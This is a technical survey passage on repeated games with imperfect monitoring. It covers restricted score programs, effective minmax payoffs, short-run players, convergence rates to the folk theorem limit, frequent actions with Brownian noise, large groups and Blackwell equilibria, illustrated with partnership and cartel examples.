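Some real cartels had information that let them treat members unequally. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, study firms that keep their prices secret but can see each other's sales, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. For a class of these markets, they show that symmetric punishments cannot sustain any collusion. Collusion becomes possible if firms that sell more than their quotas compensate those that sell less, which cartel members could do by buying from one another.

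*Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, by Demougin and Fishman, changes Green and Porter's model so that the firms sell different products and can pay one another. The firms then observe several prices instead of one, so under a technical assumption, payments that sum to zero allow the cartel to reach its efficient outcome without price wars.

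## Payoff sets of lower dimension and short-run players

The convergence theorem requires Q to have as many dimensions as there are long-run players. Q can have fewer when the players' interests coincide exactly, or when they use only strategies that keep their payoffs on a line, such as when partners always act alike. Q still contains every equilibrium payoff in these cases, but it may also contain payoffs that are not close to any equilibrium payoff.

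The convergence proof does not work when Q is a line segment in the plane, because it starts with a smooth two-dimensional set inside Q, and a segment contains no such set. Scaling down the payments from the score program does not fix this. The program allows payments that point away from the line, and even a small payment in such a direction moves the continuation payoff off the line.

### Solving the programs again in a smaller space

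In their 2007 article, Fudenberg and colleagues rule out these sideways moves. Let X be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat subset of payoff space. The restricted program for X adds one constraint to the score program:

(d) w(y) belongs to X, for every signal y.

It considers only directions parallel to X and only action profiles whose stage-game payoffs lie in X.

The algorithm starts with the whole payoff space as X₀. The first round solves the ordinary score program, which gives Q₀ = Q. If Q₀ has as many dimensions as X₀, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the next space X₁ is the affine hull of Q₀, the smallest flat space that contains it. Solving the restricted programs for X₁ gives a set Q₁, and the algorithm continues in this way until the dimension stops falling. Each new round lowers the dimension by at least one, so the algorithm always ends.

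No round removes an equilibrium payoff. Since E(δ) lies in Q₀, it also lies in X₁, so the continuation payoffs of every equilibrium satisfy (d). E(δ) therefore lies in Q₁, by the same argument used for Q. In the last round, smooth sets of the right dimension fit inside the final set, and the convergence proof works within X. The proof is particularly easy on a line, where every segment is smooth because each endpoint has only one outward direction.

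The algorithm can also end at a single point. Continuation payoffs then cannot vary, so they provide no incentives. The point is therefore an equilibrium payoff only if it is the payoff of a stage-game equilibrium.

### Three players with identical payoffs

Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample to the folk theorem shows why a second round can matter. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone sees the choices. Each player gets 1 if all three choose the same number and 0 otherwise, so the feasible payoffs are the vectors (x, x, x) with x between 0 and 1. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different numbers, so each player's minmax payoff is 0.

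The first round of the algorithm excludes none of these payoffs. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 choose 0 and player 3 chooses 1, so that everyone gets 0. Player 3 would like to switch to 0, which would give everyone 1. The program allows a penalty of 1 for player 3 and a reward for the others, which is enough to deter the switch. But no continuation of the game can penalize player 3 while rewarding the others, because the players always receive the same payoff.

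In the second round, X₁ is the line of equal payoffs, and only two directions remain. Upwards, all three choose 0 and get 1, which needs no incentives. Downwards, constraint (c′) rules out fines. Constraint (d) requires all three players to receive the same payment, so the only possible payments are common bonuses. If v is each player's payoff, the incentive constraints then give

v ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ), for every player i and every action aᵢ.

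So v is at least what any one of the three players could get by deviating. Each player puts probability of at least 1/2 on one of the two numbers. With three players and two numbers, at least two players favour the same number. The third can choose that number too, and all three then match with probability at least 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, so v ≥ 1/4.

The players reach this bound when they all toss fair coins, which is a stage-game equilibrium. The second round therefore gives the segment of payoffs from 1/4 to 1. This segment is one-dimensional, like X₁, so the algorithm stops and the segment is the limit of the equilibrium payoffs.

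### The effective minmax

The same reasoning applies to any game with observed actions in which some players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that uⱼ = c + d · uᵢ for some d > 0. Punishing player i then also punishes player j, who will depart from the punishment if that raises both their payoffs. In 1994, Quan Wen replaced the ordinary minmax with an effective minmax,

min over α of [ max over j and aⱼ of uᵢ(aⱼ, α₋ⱼ) ],

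where j ranges over player i and all players with payoffs equivalent to i's. In the three-player game it is 1/4.

Wen assumed that players can see one another's mixed actions. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the effective minmax may be higher if they see only the actions drawn. In their example, players 1 and 2 always get the same payoff and player 3 gets its negative. Player 1's payoffs are as follows, with labels added for the actions:

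| | 3 plays A, 2 plays L | 3 plays A, 2 plays R | 3 plays B, 2 plays L | 3 plays B, 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Player 1: D** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Wen's formula gives 2.5. Players 1 and 2 choose U and L while player 3 plays A and B with equal probability, and neither player 1 nor player 2 can raise their shared payoff above 2.5 by deviating.

But against U and L, player 3 gets 0 from A and −4 from B, and so would never choose B without an incentive. Making player 3 indifferent requires a fine that is 4 larger after A than after B. Player 1 gains whatever player 3 loses, and receives no fines when the aim is to minimize player 1's payoff. Player 1 therefore gets at least 4 in total, whichever action player 3 draws. Player 1 can instead be held to 3, the correct effective minmax, if player 3 chooses A for certain and player 2 chooses L at least half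 the time.

If some feasible payoff vector gives every player strictly more than their effective minmax, the limit set consists of all feasible payoffs that give every player at least their effective minmax. When no two players have equivalent payoffs, the effective and ordinary minmax are equal. The folk theorem for observed actions then holds even if the payoff set has fewer dimensions than there are players, as Abreu, Dutta and Smith showed in 1994.

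### Players who must act alike

The restricted program also applies when a restriction on strategies lowers the dimension of the payoff set. For strongly symmetric equilibria, X is the line of equal payoffs, and the permitted profiles are those in which everyone takes the same action.

In version A of the partnership game, only common fines are possible in the upward direction on this line. The fine of 10/3 after a bad signal leaves each partner with 5/3. In the downward direction, mutual shirking gives 0. These two short calculations replace the earlier search for a self-generating segment at a particular discount factor.

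Partial symmetry works the same way. In a market where all buyers act alike and all sellers act alike, X has two dimensions. Fudenberg and colleagues note that with two or more such groups, computing the equilibrium set at a fixed discount factor is difficult and sometimes infeasible. Solving the restricted programs for the limit is comparatively easy.

### Equilibria that are exactly efficient

One can test whether patient players can attain efficient payoffs exactly by requiring all continuation payoffs to stay on the line or plane that contains a face of the efficient frontier, such as an edge of V*. Players may then use only profiles whose stage-game payoffs also lie on that line or plane. If the algorithm gives a nonempty set, sufficiently patient players can attain every payoff in its relative interior exactly.

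Version B of the partnership game fails this test. Partner 1 works in every profile on the edge of the feasible set from (2, 2) to (−1, 3), and so always needs an incentive. Partner 1's payment, averaged over partner 2's signal, must be at least 10/3 higher when partner 1's own signal is good than when it is bad.

At partner 1's best point in the set, only fines are possible. They reduce partner 1's payoff by at least 0.1 · 10/3 = 1/3 on average, and today's payoff is at most 2, so partner 1 gets at most 5/3. At partner 1's worst point, only bonuses are possible. They add at least 0.9 · 10/3 = 3 on average, and today's payoff is at least −1, so partner 1 gets at least 2. The lowest payoff would have to exceed the highest, so the set is empty.

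The other edge fails for the same reason. Since every signal can occur in version B, an equilibrium with an efficient payoff would have to keep all its continuation payoffs on one edge. So the partners cannot exactly attain any efficient payoff at any δ below 1.

The colleagues who share a van can do better, because they can decide which of them has priority when their needs are equal. Suppose each announces a number from 1 to 4, whoever announces the higher number gets the van, and a coin toss settles ties. The colleague with priority that day announces 4 for a high need and 2 for a low one, and the other announces 3 or 1. The van then always goes where it is worth most, so the total payoff is the efficient 3.25. The colleague with priority gets 2.25 and the other gets 1.

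Honesty is optimal if the colleague with priority gives up 1 in future payoffs to the other whenever the announcements are 4 and 1. Exaggerating a low need raises a colleague's chance of getting the van by 1/2, which is worth 1/2, but it also lowers expected transfers by 1/2, by making the colleague either more likely to give a transfer or less likely to receive one. Understating a high need lowers the chance of getting the van by 1/2, a loss of 2, and improves expected transfers by only 1/2.

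After these transfers, the averages are 2 and 1.25. The favoured colleague makes transfers but never receives them, as the program requires at that end of the line. Exchanging the roles gives the other end. Patient colleagues can therefore attain exactly any division of 3.25 that gives each more than 1.25.

A colleague might also announce a number that belongs to the other's role, but everyone would notice. The two can then respond by both announcing 4 every day from then on, which is a stage-game equilibrium worth 1.25 to each. This threat doesn't lower their payoffs because they never have to carry it out.

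Athey and Bagwell used threats of this kind in 2001 to construct exactly efficient equilibria for two firms with privately known costs. The firms report their costs and then set prices, and a price that does not match the report triggers a return to the one-period equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues generalize this result. Their modified algorithm restricts continuation payoffs to the efficient face only after signals that can occur in equilibrium, and it drops the incentive constraints for deviations that may produce any other signal.

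### Agreements that nobody wants to reopen

Many punishments are vulnerable to renegotiation. After a bad signal in version A, for example, both partners would be better off agreeing to ignore it.

This problem disappears if continuation payoffs are efficient after every history, including those that follow a deviation. A change that benefits one player must then hurt another, so the players never unanimously prefer a different equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues describe this as a strong form of renegotiation-proofness.

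The van arrangement does not quite have this property, because both colleagues would want to abandon the punishment for announcing a wrong number. They would not need that punishment if a booking system accepted only the two numbers that belong to each role. The remaining transfers only change who benefits later, so one colleague would always object to cancelling them.

### Players who play only once

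A firm may stay in business for decades while most of its customers buy once. Such customers are short-run players, who know the public history but care only about the current period, so in every period they play a best reply to what they expect the others to do.

An action profile is admissible if every short-run player's action is a best reply to it. The feasible set for the long-run players consists of the weighted averages of their payoffs from admissible profiles. Long-run players may take actions that are not best replies, because future payoffs can give them a reason to.

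This restriction can eliminate cooperation. If a new partner 2 arrives each period in the partnership game, that partner always shirks. Partner 1 then gets −1 from working and 0 from shirking, so both shirk forever. Cooperation would again be possible if partner 2 moved first and partner 1 could punish shirking within the same period.

Short-run players also change the minmax payoff. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, take the minimum only over admissible profiles. In one of their examples, a short-run player could hold the long-run player to −2, but only with an action that is never a best reply. The lowest credible payoff is 0, and the short-run player will choose the punishing action only if, at least half the time, the long-run player takes an action that lowers its own payoff. The long-run player therefore needs a later reward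 for taking part in the punishment.

The score program needs only small changes. It maximizes over admissible profiles, and the weights, payments and incentive constraints apply only to the long-run players.

### Why randomizing is expensive

With these definitions, Fudenberg and colleagues obtain a folk theorem if players can inspect one another's randomizing devices after each period. If they see only the actions drawn, it can fail. In the following game, player 1 is long-run and a new player 2 arrives each period:

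| Player 2's action | Player 1's payoff from U | Player 1's payoff from D | Player 2's payoff against U | Player 2's payoff against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **M** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **R** | −1 | 0 | −100 | 3 |

Player 2 chooses L only if the probability of D is between 1/2 and 100/101. Player 1's best admissible payoff is 3, which player 1 gets by tossing a coin to choose between U and D while player 2 plays L. If others can check the coin, a patient player 1 can attain this payoff.

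Otherwise, player 1 would choose U every time and claim that the coin had landed that way. Player 1 is willing to randomize only when indifferent, so playing U must bring a later loss of 2. In the program, the direction that maximizes player 1's payoff allows later losses but no later gains. Player 1 therefore gets no more than the payoff from D, which is 2. If player 2 never plays L, player 1's payoff today is at most 1, so 2 is the upper limit at every discount factor.

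In general, long-run player i can never get more than

cᵢ = max over admissible α of [ min of uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) over the actions aᵢ that αᵢ uses ].

The most profitable action in a mixture brings no lasting benefit, because continuation play has to offset the extra payoff it gives. With a single long-run player and observed actions, the limit set is the interval from the minmax payoff to this cap, which is 0 to 2 in the example.

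When all players are long-run, they don't need to randomize on the equilibrium path, since future punishments can deter deviations from pure actions. Here player 1 has to randomize because otherwise player 2 won't choose L.

Fudenberg and colleagues also give equilibria for payoffs between those of a stage-game equilibrium and the cap. The players compare player 1's accumulated payoff with a target. While it is above the target, they play the stage-game equilibrium. Otherwise, they play the profile that attains the cap.

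If player 1 cares only about the long-run average payoff, such accounts can again support a payoff of 3. Lucky and unlucky draws balance out over time, so compensating for them does not lower the average. As in Radner's partnerships, the equilibrium set changes abruptly when players go from discounting very little to not discounting at all.

### Noise adds to the cost

Fudenberg and Levine extend the analysis to several long-run players whose actions produce noisy signals. They assume that each long-run player has a separate signal (a product structure) and that each signal varies enough to distinguish that player's actions. Q is then the feasible set with a lower and an upper limit on each long-run player's payoff.

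Directions that weight two or more long-run players impose no further loss. One player can absorb the others' gains and losses without gaining a new incentive to deviate, because that player's actions do not affect the others' signals. Only the limits for individual players remain, and one can compute each as if that player were the only long-run player.

With observed actions, the upper limit on player i's payoff is cᵢ. With imperfect monitoring, the limit is strictly lower if every signal is possible after every action and no profile attains cᵢ with player i playing a stage-game best reply.

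Fudenberg and Levine use the game above as an illustration, with a signal that reports player 1's action incorrectly with probability ε. To offset the gain of 2 from U, the fine after a report of U must be 2/(1 − 2ε). Player 1 sometimes pays it after choosing D, so the highest payoff is

2 − 2ε/(1 − 2ε), for ε up to 1/5.

At an error rate of 10%, this is 1.75. At 20%, it falls to 4/3, which player 1 can get from a stage-game equilibrium without any fines.

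The signal satisfies pairwise full rank, and if player 2 were also long-run, the noise would not change the limit set. With a short-run player 2, pairwise full rank no longer guarantees this, and the problem arises in the direction that weights only player 1. If both players were long-run, player 1 would already be playing a best reply in the profile that is best for player 1, so no fines would be necessary. When player 2 is short-run, the best profile for player 1 requires player 1 to choose D half the time despite preferring U.

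### Two capitalists and a merger

Fudenberg and Levine apply the theory to long-lived capitalists who fund production with money from short-lived investors. Investors do not live long enough to credibly promise to repay loans, so they leave production to the capitalists. Each capitalist consumes part of the output and pays the rest as dividends. Investors see the dividends but not the output, so they can't distinguish an unlucky capitalist from a greedy one.

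To make capitalists pay dividends when output is high, investors must punish those who pay nothing, including honest ones with low output. If there is only one capitalist, investors have to withdraw from the market to punish him, which wastes productive opportunities. The capitalist therefore gets less than the efficient payoff at every discount factor, and the loss grows with the uncertainty about output. If output were certain, a patient capitalist could attain the efficient payoff.

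With several capitalists, investors can punish one by moving their money to another, so the punished capitalist still loses but production continues. With enough capitalists, the efficiency loss disappears, even though adding them doesn't change the information about each one or the total that production can yield.

A merger can hurt both owners because each capitalist's payoff is limited. Let c be the most that one capitalist can earn in equilibrium and s the efficient total, with c less than s. Two competing capitalists can each earn up to c as long as their total does not exceed s, so with an equal division each can approach the smaller of c and s/2. If they merge, the new firm is a single capitalist and can earn at most c, so each owner's half is at most c/2, which is less than both c and s/2.

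In earlier models of durable goods, by Ausubel and Deneckere and by Gul, competition can also raise sellers' profits, but for a different reason. A monopolist may be unable to commit to a high price, but two sellers can sustain one because each fears a price war. The higher price excludes willing buyers and makes the market less efficient, whereas competition between the capitalists raises their combined profit by making the market more efficient.

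## How patient the players must be

The folk theorem holds the distribution of signals fixed as δ tends to 1. It guarantees that some δ below 1 is high enough for any target strictly inside V*, but it does not give the value. One boundary point of the disc in version B needed a δ of about 0.973. In many applications, the distribution of signals changes with δ. Firms that set prices daily instead of monthly have a higher δ per period but learn less in each period.

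### How fast equilibrium payoffs approach the limit

In *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?* (2016), Hörner and Takahashi measured how the distance between E(δ) and V* shrinks as δ approaches 1. One of their examples has the same payoffs as the partnership game, so their results apply to version B, where each partner has a separate signal. No perfect public equilibrium has payoffs closer to (2, 2) than a constant times √(1 − δ), and some equilibria come that close.

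The condition for a self-generating set explains this rate. If the payments have length at most X, the boundary has radius R, and the score exceeds the weighted payoff by g, the continuation payoffs fit into the set when

[(1 − δ)/δ] · X² ≤ 2Rg.

Suppose a self-generating set must come within a distance d of (2, 2). V* has a corner there, so a disc inside V* that comes within d of the corner has a radius of at most about 8.5d. The gap g also shrinks in proportion to d, while the transfers that motivate both partners stay the same size. The right side is therefore of order d², so d can shrink no faster than the square root of 1 − δ.

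Convergence is slower at the corner (0, 8/3). Some outward directions there are close to (−1, 0) and give partner 2's payoff little weight. Partner 1 still has to work, and whenever partner 1 gains after a good signal, partner 2 must gain much more to keep the weighted sum constant. Getting within d of the corner therefore requires payments of order 1/d. The gap g no longer shrinks, because ES gives partner 1 a payoff of −1, well beyond the edge of V*. The condition now requires 1 − δ to be at most a constant multiple of d³, so the whole equilibrium set of version B converges at the rate (1 − δ)^(1/3).

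Other games can have both problems. In Hörner and Takahashi's worst case, player 2 can lose 1 to hold player 1's payoff to 0. Otherwise, player 1 chooses whether both get 1 or both get 0. Both minmax payoffs are 0, but approaching (0, 0) requires transfers of order 1/d while the gap shrinks in proportion to d. The resulting rate of convergence is (1 − δ)^(1/4). Convergence is no slower in any game where every pure profile has pairwise full rank and each player has a minmax profile with individual full rank for the others.

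Noise is only part of the reason convergence is slow in this game. Suppose the players observe each other's actions, and player 2 punishes a deviation by player 1 for T periods. The punishment deters player 1 only if (1 − δᵀ)v₁ ≥ 1 − δ, and player 2 is willing to punish only if δᵀv₂ ≥ 1 − δᵀ. Multiplying the two conditions gives v₁v₂ ≥ (1 − δ)/δᵀ. Player 2 never gets more than player 1 in this game, so v₁ is at least of order √(1 − δ) even without noise.

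With observed actions, however, such delays affect only payoffs at the minmax level, because patient players can attain all higher payoffs exactly. For almost all stage games, the whole set converges at the rate 1 − δ or faster.

Rare observation does not slow convergence the way false alarms do. Hörner and Takahashi consider players who, in each period, see the whole action profile with probability q and nothing otherwise. These players can sustain every payoff that players who always see the actions can sustain at the discount factor δq/(1 − δ + δq). If δ is 0.99 and q is only 0.1, this equivalent discount factor is still 0.908.

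### Smooth frontiers and secret reviews

The square-root rate at (2, 2) comes from the corner. When players choose from a continuum of actions, the efficient frontier may be a smooth curve, and a set with a fixed radius R can then get arbitrarily close to it. Only g shrinks, so the distance falls in proportion to 1 − δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, prove this for frontiers with positive curvature, at payoffs strictly between each player's minmax and highest feasible payoff.

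| What the players approach | Payments X | Radius R | Gap g | Rate | Fall in 1 − δ that halves the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth efficient frontier | fixed | fixed | order d | 1 − δ | by a factor of 2 |
| (2, 2) in version B | fixed | order d | order d | (1 − δ)^(1/2) | by a factor of 4 |
| (0, 8/3) in version B | order 1/d | order d | fixed | (1 − δ)^(1/3) | by a factor of 8 |
| (0, 0) in the worst case | order 1/d | order d | order d | (1 − δ)^(1/4) | by a factor of 16 |

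At δ = 0.98, the square root of 1 − δ is 0.14, the cube root 0.27 and the fourth root 0.38. The actual distances are these numbers multiplied by factors that depend on the game and its signals.

Hörner and Takahashi left open whether private strategies could speed up convergence. Sugaya and Wolitzky answer this by letting a mediator observe all the signals and keep them secret. The mediator can judge more accurately by reviewing a long block of periods before punishing anyone. But a single judgement must then deter shirking throughout the block, so the punishment has to be large, and large punishments are harder to turn into transfers. These effects nearly cancel. At an efficient corner, secrecy reduces the loss by at most a factor of order √(−log(1 − δ)), which is 2.1 at δ = 0.99 and 3.0 at δ = 0.9999. On a smooth frontier, it reduces the loss by at most a constant factor.

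### Moving more often

So far, the signal has stayed the same as δ rises. Now let each period last Δ units of time and let r be the discount rate per unit of time, so that δ = e^(−rΔ). Shortening the period or lowering the discount rate raises δ, and the two changes are equivalent when actions are observed.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that lowering the interest rate, shortening the period and reporting accumulated information sooner have different effects when signals are noisy. Lowering the interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but when the rate is already low, the other two changes make less cooperation possible.

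The partnership payoffs illustrate why. Suppose both partners must always act alike, and let L be the factor by which one partner's shirking raises the probability of the signals that trigger punishment. The earlier formula for the loss can then be written as

best symmetric payoff = 2 − 1/(L − 1).

First, suppose the signal consists of accidents, which occur at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time when both partners work and 0.4 when one shirks. In a short period of length Δ, the chance of an accident is about 0.1Δ or 0.4Δ, so L is close to 4. As the periods shorten, the loss tends to 1/3 and the payoff to 5/3.

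The punishment must also be large enough. Shirking for a moment raises a partner's average payoff by rΔ and the chance of an accident by 0.3Δ, so an accident must lower each partner's average payoff from then on by at least r/0.3. That payoff can fall by at most 5/3, so r can be at most 0.5. At r = 0.5, the partners must shirk forever after the first accident, but when r is lower they can sometimes forgive an accident.

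Suppose instead that the signal consists of breakthroughs, which occur at a rate of 0.4 when both partners work and 0.1 when one shirks. The strongest evidence of shirking is a period without a breakthrough, for which L = e^(0.3Δ). When Δ = 2, the best symmetric payoff from joint effort is 0.78, if the partners are patient enough. When Δ is less than about 1.35, the loss exceeds 2 and they cannot sustain joint effort. As Δ tends to 0, L tends to 1 and the best symmetric payoff falls to 0, because almost every short period passes without a breakthrough even when both partners work, so they would be punishing each other almost constantly.

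Longer periods can help even when the signal is bad news. At r = 0.04 and Δ = 1, the partners can ignore a single accident and punish only after two or more in the same period. Two or more accidents occur with probability 0.005 when both partners work and 0.062 when one shirks, so L is about 13 and each partner gets 1.92. In a very short period, two accidents are too unlikely for this threat to deter shirking, so the partners must punish after single accidents and their payoff falls to 1.67.

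Delayed reports can recover part of the difference. Suppose the partners can change their effort at any moment but learn the number of accidents only once per unit of time. A partner might shirk for only a few moments, which barely changes the chance of two accidents, so the punishment has to be harsher than when effort is fixed for the whole period. Each partner still gets about 1.82. If they learned of each accident immediately, a partner's incentives would depend on whether one had already happened.

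### Why continuous noise defeats joint punishment

Many signals change gradually rather than arriving as separate events. Suppose the partners observe a running total, such as cumulative revenue, that follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path with a constant drift. Shirking lowers the drift by m, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ over one unit of time. Over a period of length Δ, shirking lowers the expected change in the total by mΔ, while the standard deviation of that change is σ√Δ. Shirking therefore shifts the change by only (m/σ)√Δ standard deviations, which tends to 0 as Δ does.

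Partners who act alike can punish each other whenever the result is more than z standard deviations below its mean. If φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function, the expected loss is approximately

Φ(−z) / [φ(z) · (m/σ)√Δ], or about σ/(m z √Δ) when z is large.

A stricter cutoff reduces this loss because extreme results are better evidence of shirking. To keep the loss bounded as the period length Δ shrinks, the cutoff z would have to grow like 1/√Δ. But results that extreme are so unlikely that no feasible punishment after them could deter shirking.

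For example, let m = σ, r = 0.1 and Δ = 0.0001. Even if the partners could take 2 from each other as a punishment, the cutoff could be at most about 3.7 standard deviations. Each partner would then lose about 25 on average to false alarms, far more than the 2 they gain from cooperating.

Firms that sell the same product and observe only its price face a similar problem because they struggle to tell which of them cheated. In 2007, Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved that a duopoly cannot collude when the firms act frequently and the noise is Brownian.

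Brownian signals can still support transfers. If each partner has a separate running total, as in a continuous counterpart of version B, a partner whose total falls short can give up future payoff to the other in proportion to the shortfall. False alarms then move value between the partners without destroying it. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) generalizes this contrast for two players. Sudden events can effectively support both transfers and joint punishments, but continuous Brownian information can support only transfers.

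These results assume that actions change the drift of the Brownian motion but not its volatility. If shirking also changed the volatility, even short periods could provide strong evidence of it.

### Patience relative to information

In the 2023 article that introduced their χ² measure of detectability, Sugaya and Wolitzky combine patience and information in a single bound. For every Nash equilibrium and every way of deviating,

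average gain from the deviation ≤ √( [δ/(1 − δ)] · χ² · V ).

Here V is the variance of the player's stage-game payoff. The gain, χ² and V are averages over all periods, with period t weighted by (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹. The bound also holds when the players receive private signals, and even when a mediator sees everyone's signals and tells the players what to do.

The proof tracks the variation in continuation payoffs. To deter a deviation in one period, a player's continuation payoff must vary with the signal, and the required variance is inversely proportional to χ². These variances add up across periods. But continuation payoffs are expectations of what the player will eventually receive, so they cannot keep varying unless the player's actual payoffs vary too. If V is too small, deviating in some period must be profitable.

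Earlier bounds applied to one history at a time and were of order 1/(1 − δ). A player can have a very strong incentive after one history if much of the later play depends on it, but this leaves less variation in payoffs to motivate the player after other histories. Sugaya and Wolitzky average over histories and obtain a bound of order 1/√(1 − δ).

In version B, the deviation "always shirk" gains a partner 1 in each period in which that partner was supposed to work. Applying the bound to both partners limits their average payoff in any Nash equilibrium:

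| Chance of a bad signal, working → shirking | χ² | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.4 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 1.9998 |
| 0.1 → 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.98 |

Dividing χ² by 100 has almost the same effect as multiplying 1 − δ by 100. If χ² is small enough relative to 1 − δ for every deviation, all equilibria are close to what players could sustain in a single period.

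Conversely, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for signals with a product structure. It covers the set of payoffs that are at least as good for everyone as some average of stage-game equilibria. For any margin ε, there is a constant k such that players can attain every payoff in this set at least ε from its boundary if χ²/(1 − δ) exceeds k for every deviation that always departs from the prescribed action, and p(y|a)/(1 − δ) exceeds k for every signal and action profile. The second condition rules out incentives that depend on very rare signals, because these incentives would require continuation payoffs too large to fit into the equilibrium set.

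The same k works for all such signals, so δ and the signal can change together. With frequent moves, both χ² and 1 − δ are proportional to the period length Δ. Their ratio therefore approaches a limit that depends on the discount rate r, so shortening the periods is not enough for the folk theorem to hold. The theorem does hold if r also tends to 0, which extends Sannikov and Skrzypacz's two-player folk theorem to any number of players.

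The level of patience known to be necessary can be far below the level known to be sufficient. Sugaya and Wolitzky study a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and each player controls the drift of a separate, nearly Brownian signal. The players can attain 0.9 each only if χ²/(1 − δ) is at least 2, but Sugaya and Wolitzky's construction guarantees this payoff only when the ratio is at least about 339. The gap is partly because the general bound does not account for how quickly incentives become harder to provide near the efficient frontier.

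### Large groups

The standard folk theorem also holds the number of players fixed. A single public signal can be enough to deter shirking in a group of any size if one person's shirking is certain to change it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, show that this depends on there being no individual noise. In their model, each player's action produces a random individual outcome, independently of the others, and the public signal depends only on these outcomes.

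The channel capacity C measures the signal's information as the most that the signal can reduce uncertainty about the outcomes on average. In a group of N players, cooperation is impossible if 1 − δ is much larger than C/N, the capacity per player. For cooperation to remain possible at a given level of patience, C must therefore grow in proportion to N.

This requirement is nearly sufficient under random auditing, where everyone sees each player's outcome with probability C/N. A folk theorem then holds if (1 − δ)(N log N)/C tends to 0. For example, in a group of 1,000 where each member has a 1% chance of being audited, 1/(1 − δ) must be much larger than 100 · log 1,000, or about 690 periods.

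Collective punishments require far more patience. Suppose each member has a good outcome with probability 0.9 when working and 0.6 when shirking, and gains 1 by shirking. The group punishes everyone when too many outcomes are bad. If a share s of the outcomes is bad, one member's shirking makes that result 2/3 + (10/3)s times as likely. To keep each member's loss from false alarms to at most 1, this factor must be about 2, so the group should punish only when at least 40% of the outcomes are bad.

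When everyone works, this happens with probability 0.013 in a group of ten, but only about 3 · 10⁻¹⁵ in a group of 100. In the larger group, one member's shirking roughly doubles that probability, so a punishment that lowers each member's payoff by 2 can deter shirking only if 1 − δ is below about 6 · 10⁻¹⁵.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove the general result for equilibria whose continuation payoffs all lie on one line, including strongly symmetric equilibria. In these equilibria, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow exponentially with N. They relate this to the impossibility of collusion under Brownian noise, where one player's action also has little effect on the signal relative to the noise.

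They argue that large groups must instead target the individuals who break the rules. Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers, monitors their sales and can search their sugar shacks, seize their syrup and fine them.

### When the discount factor is uncertain

Even very patient players may not know exactly how patient they are or how long their relationship will last. The folk theorem's strategies can be sensitive to both because they adjust the continuation payoffs to the exact δ.

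In version A's tolerant grim trigger, for example, the partners forgive a bad signal with probability 7/9 and otherwise shirk forever. At δ = 0.9, this probability makes each of them exactly indifferent between working and shirking. If the true δ is 0.89, both prefer to shirk. If it is 0.99, they still work, but they forgive too rarely, and each gets 0.63 instead of 5/3.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* studies strategies that form an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ. The name comes from David Blackwell, who introduced the corresponding criterion for individual decisions in 1962.

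The requirement severely restricts randomization. If a player is indifferent between two actions at every δ in some interval, the difference between the actions' total payoffs is a power series in δ that equals zero throughout the interval. Every coefficient must then be zero, so the two actions must give the same expected payoff today and in each later period.

In the partnership game, shirking always gains a partner 1 today, so neither partner can ever randomize in a Blackwell equilibrium. This lowers the total payoff they can reach in version C, where the signal depends only on how many partners work. Patient partners who know δ can approach the efficient total of 4 by having one of them shirk occasionally, but without randomization they cannot exceed 10/3.

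In other games, two actions can give the same payoff today but affect later play differently. For almost all payoffs and signal distributions, in a Blackwell equilibrium without public randomization, the players must play either a pure profile or a Nash equilibrium of the stage game after every public history. At any other profile, some player could gain today by deviating, so later play must depend on the signal. But a randomizing player's actions generally produce different signal probabilities, and therefore different expected payoffs in some later period.

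The article illustrates this drawback with the partnership payoffs and a signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both partners work, 0.8 if one works and 0.1 if neither does. Patient partners who use pure actions can get at most 1 each. If both shirk about 5% of the time, each can get 1.04, because a partner's shirking is much easier to detect when the other is also shirking. They can do this only if they know δ precisely.

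Nevertheless, a folk theorem holds without public randomization if every pure profile has pairwise full rank and, for at least one profile, there is a set of signals that becomes less likely whenever any player deviates. Each player's payoff must also exceed the lower of the player's worst stage-game equilibrium payoff and the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player with pure actions. Version B meets these conditions, so patient partners can still attain every payoff strictly inside V*.

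The proof first gives players strict incentives, so that the strategies remain an equilibrium over a small range of discount factors. It then extends this range by occasionally restarting the game. If a public random draw restarts play with probability ρ after each period, players with discount factor δ have the same incentives and expected payoffs as they would at δ(1 − ρ) without restarts. For any δ close to 1, ρ can therefore be chosen so that δ(1 − ρ) falls within the small range.

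The same method fixes the tolerant grim trigger. The partners forgive a bad signal with probability 8/11 and restart the game with probability 0.1 after each period. These strategies form an equilibrium at every δ above 0.978, and each partner's payoff always lies between 1.61 and 1.67.

If there is no public draw, players can generate the randomness themselves. They periodically play a test profile and use the resulting signal to decide whether to restart. Since players may disagree about whether to restart, the strategies reward everyone when the test profile's most likely signal occurs.

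The folk theorem for product-structured signals with public randomization and individual full rank also allows punishers to mix actions that give them the same payoff today. Because these actions may affect the signal differently, the strategies use the public draw to adjust the probabilities of the continuations so that every action in the mixture leads to the same distribution of future play. The punisher is then indifferent among these actions at every δ.

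## Private strategies, unknown signals and other extensions

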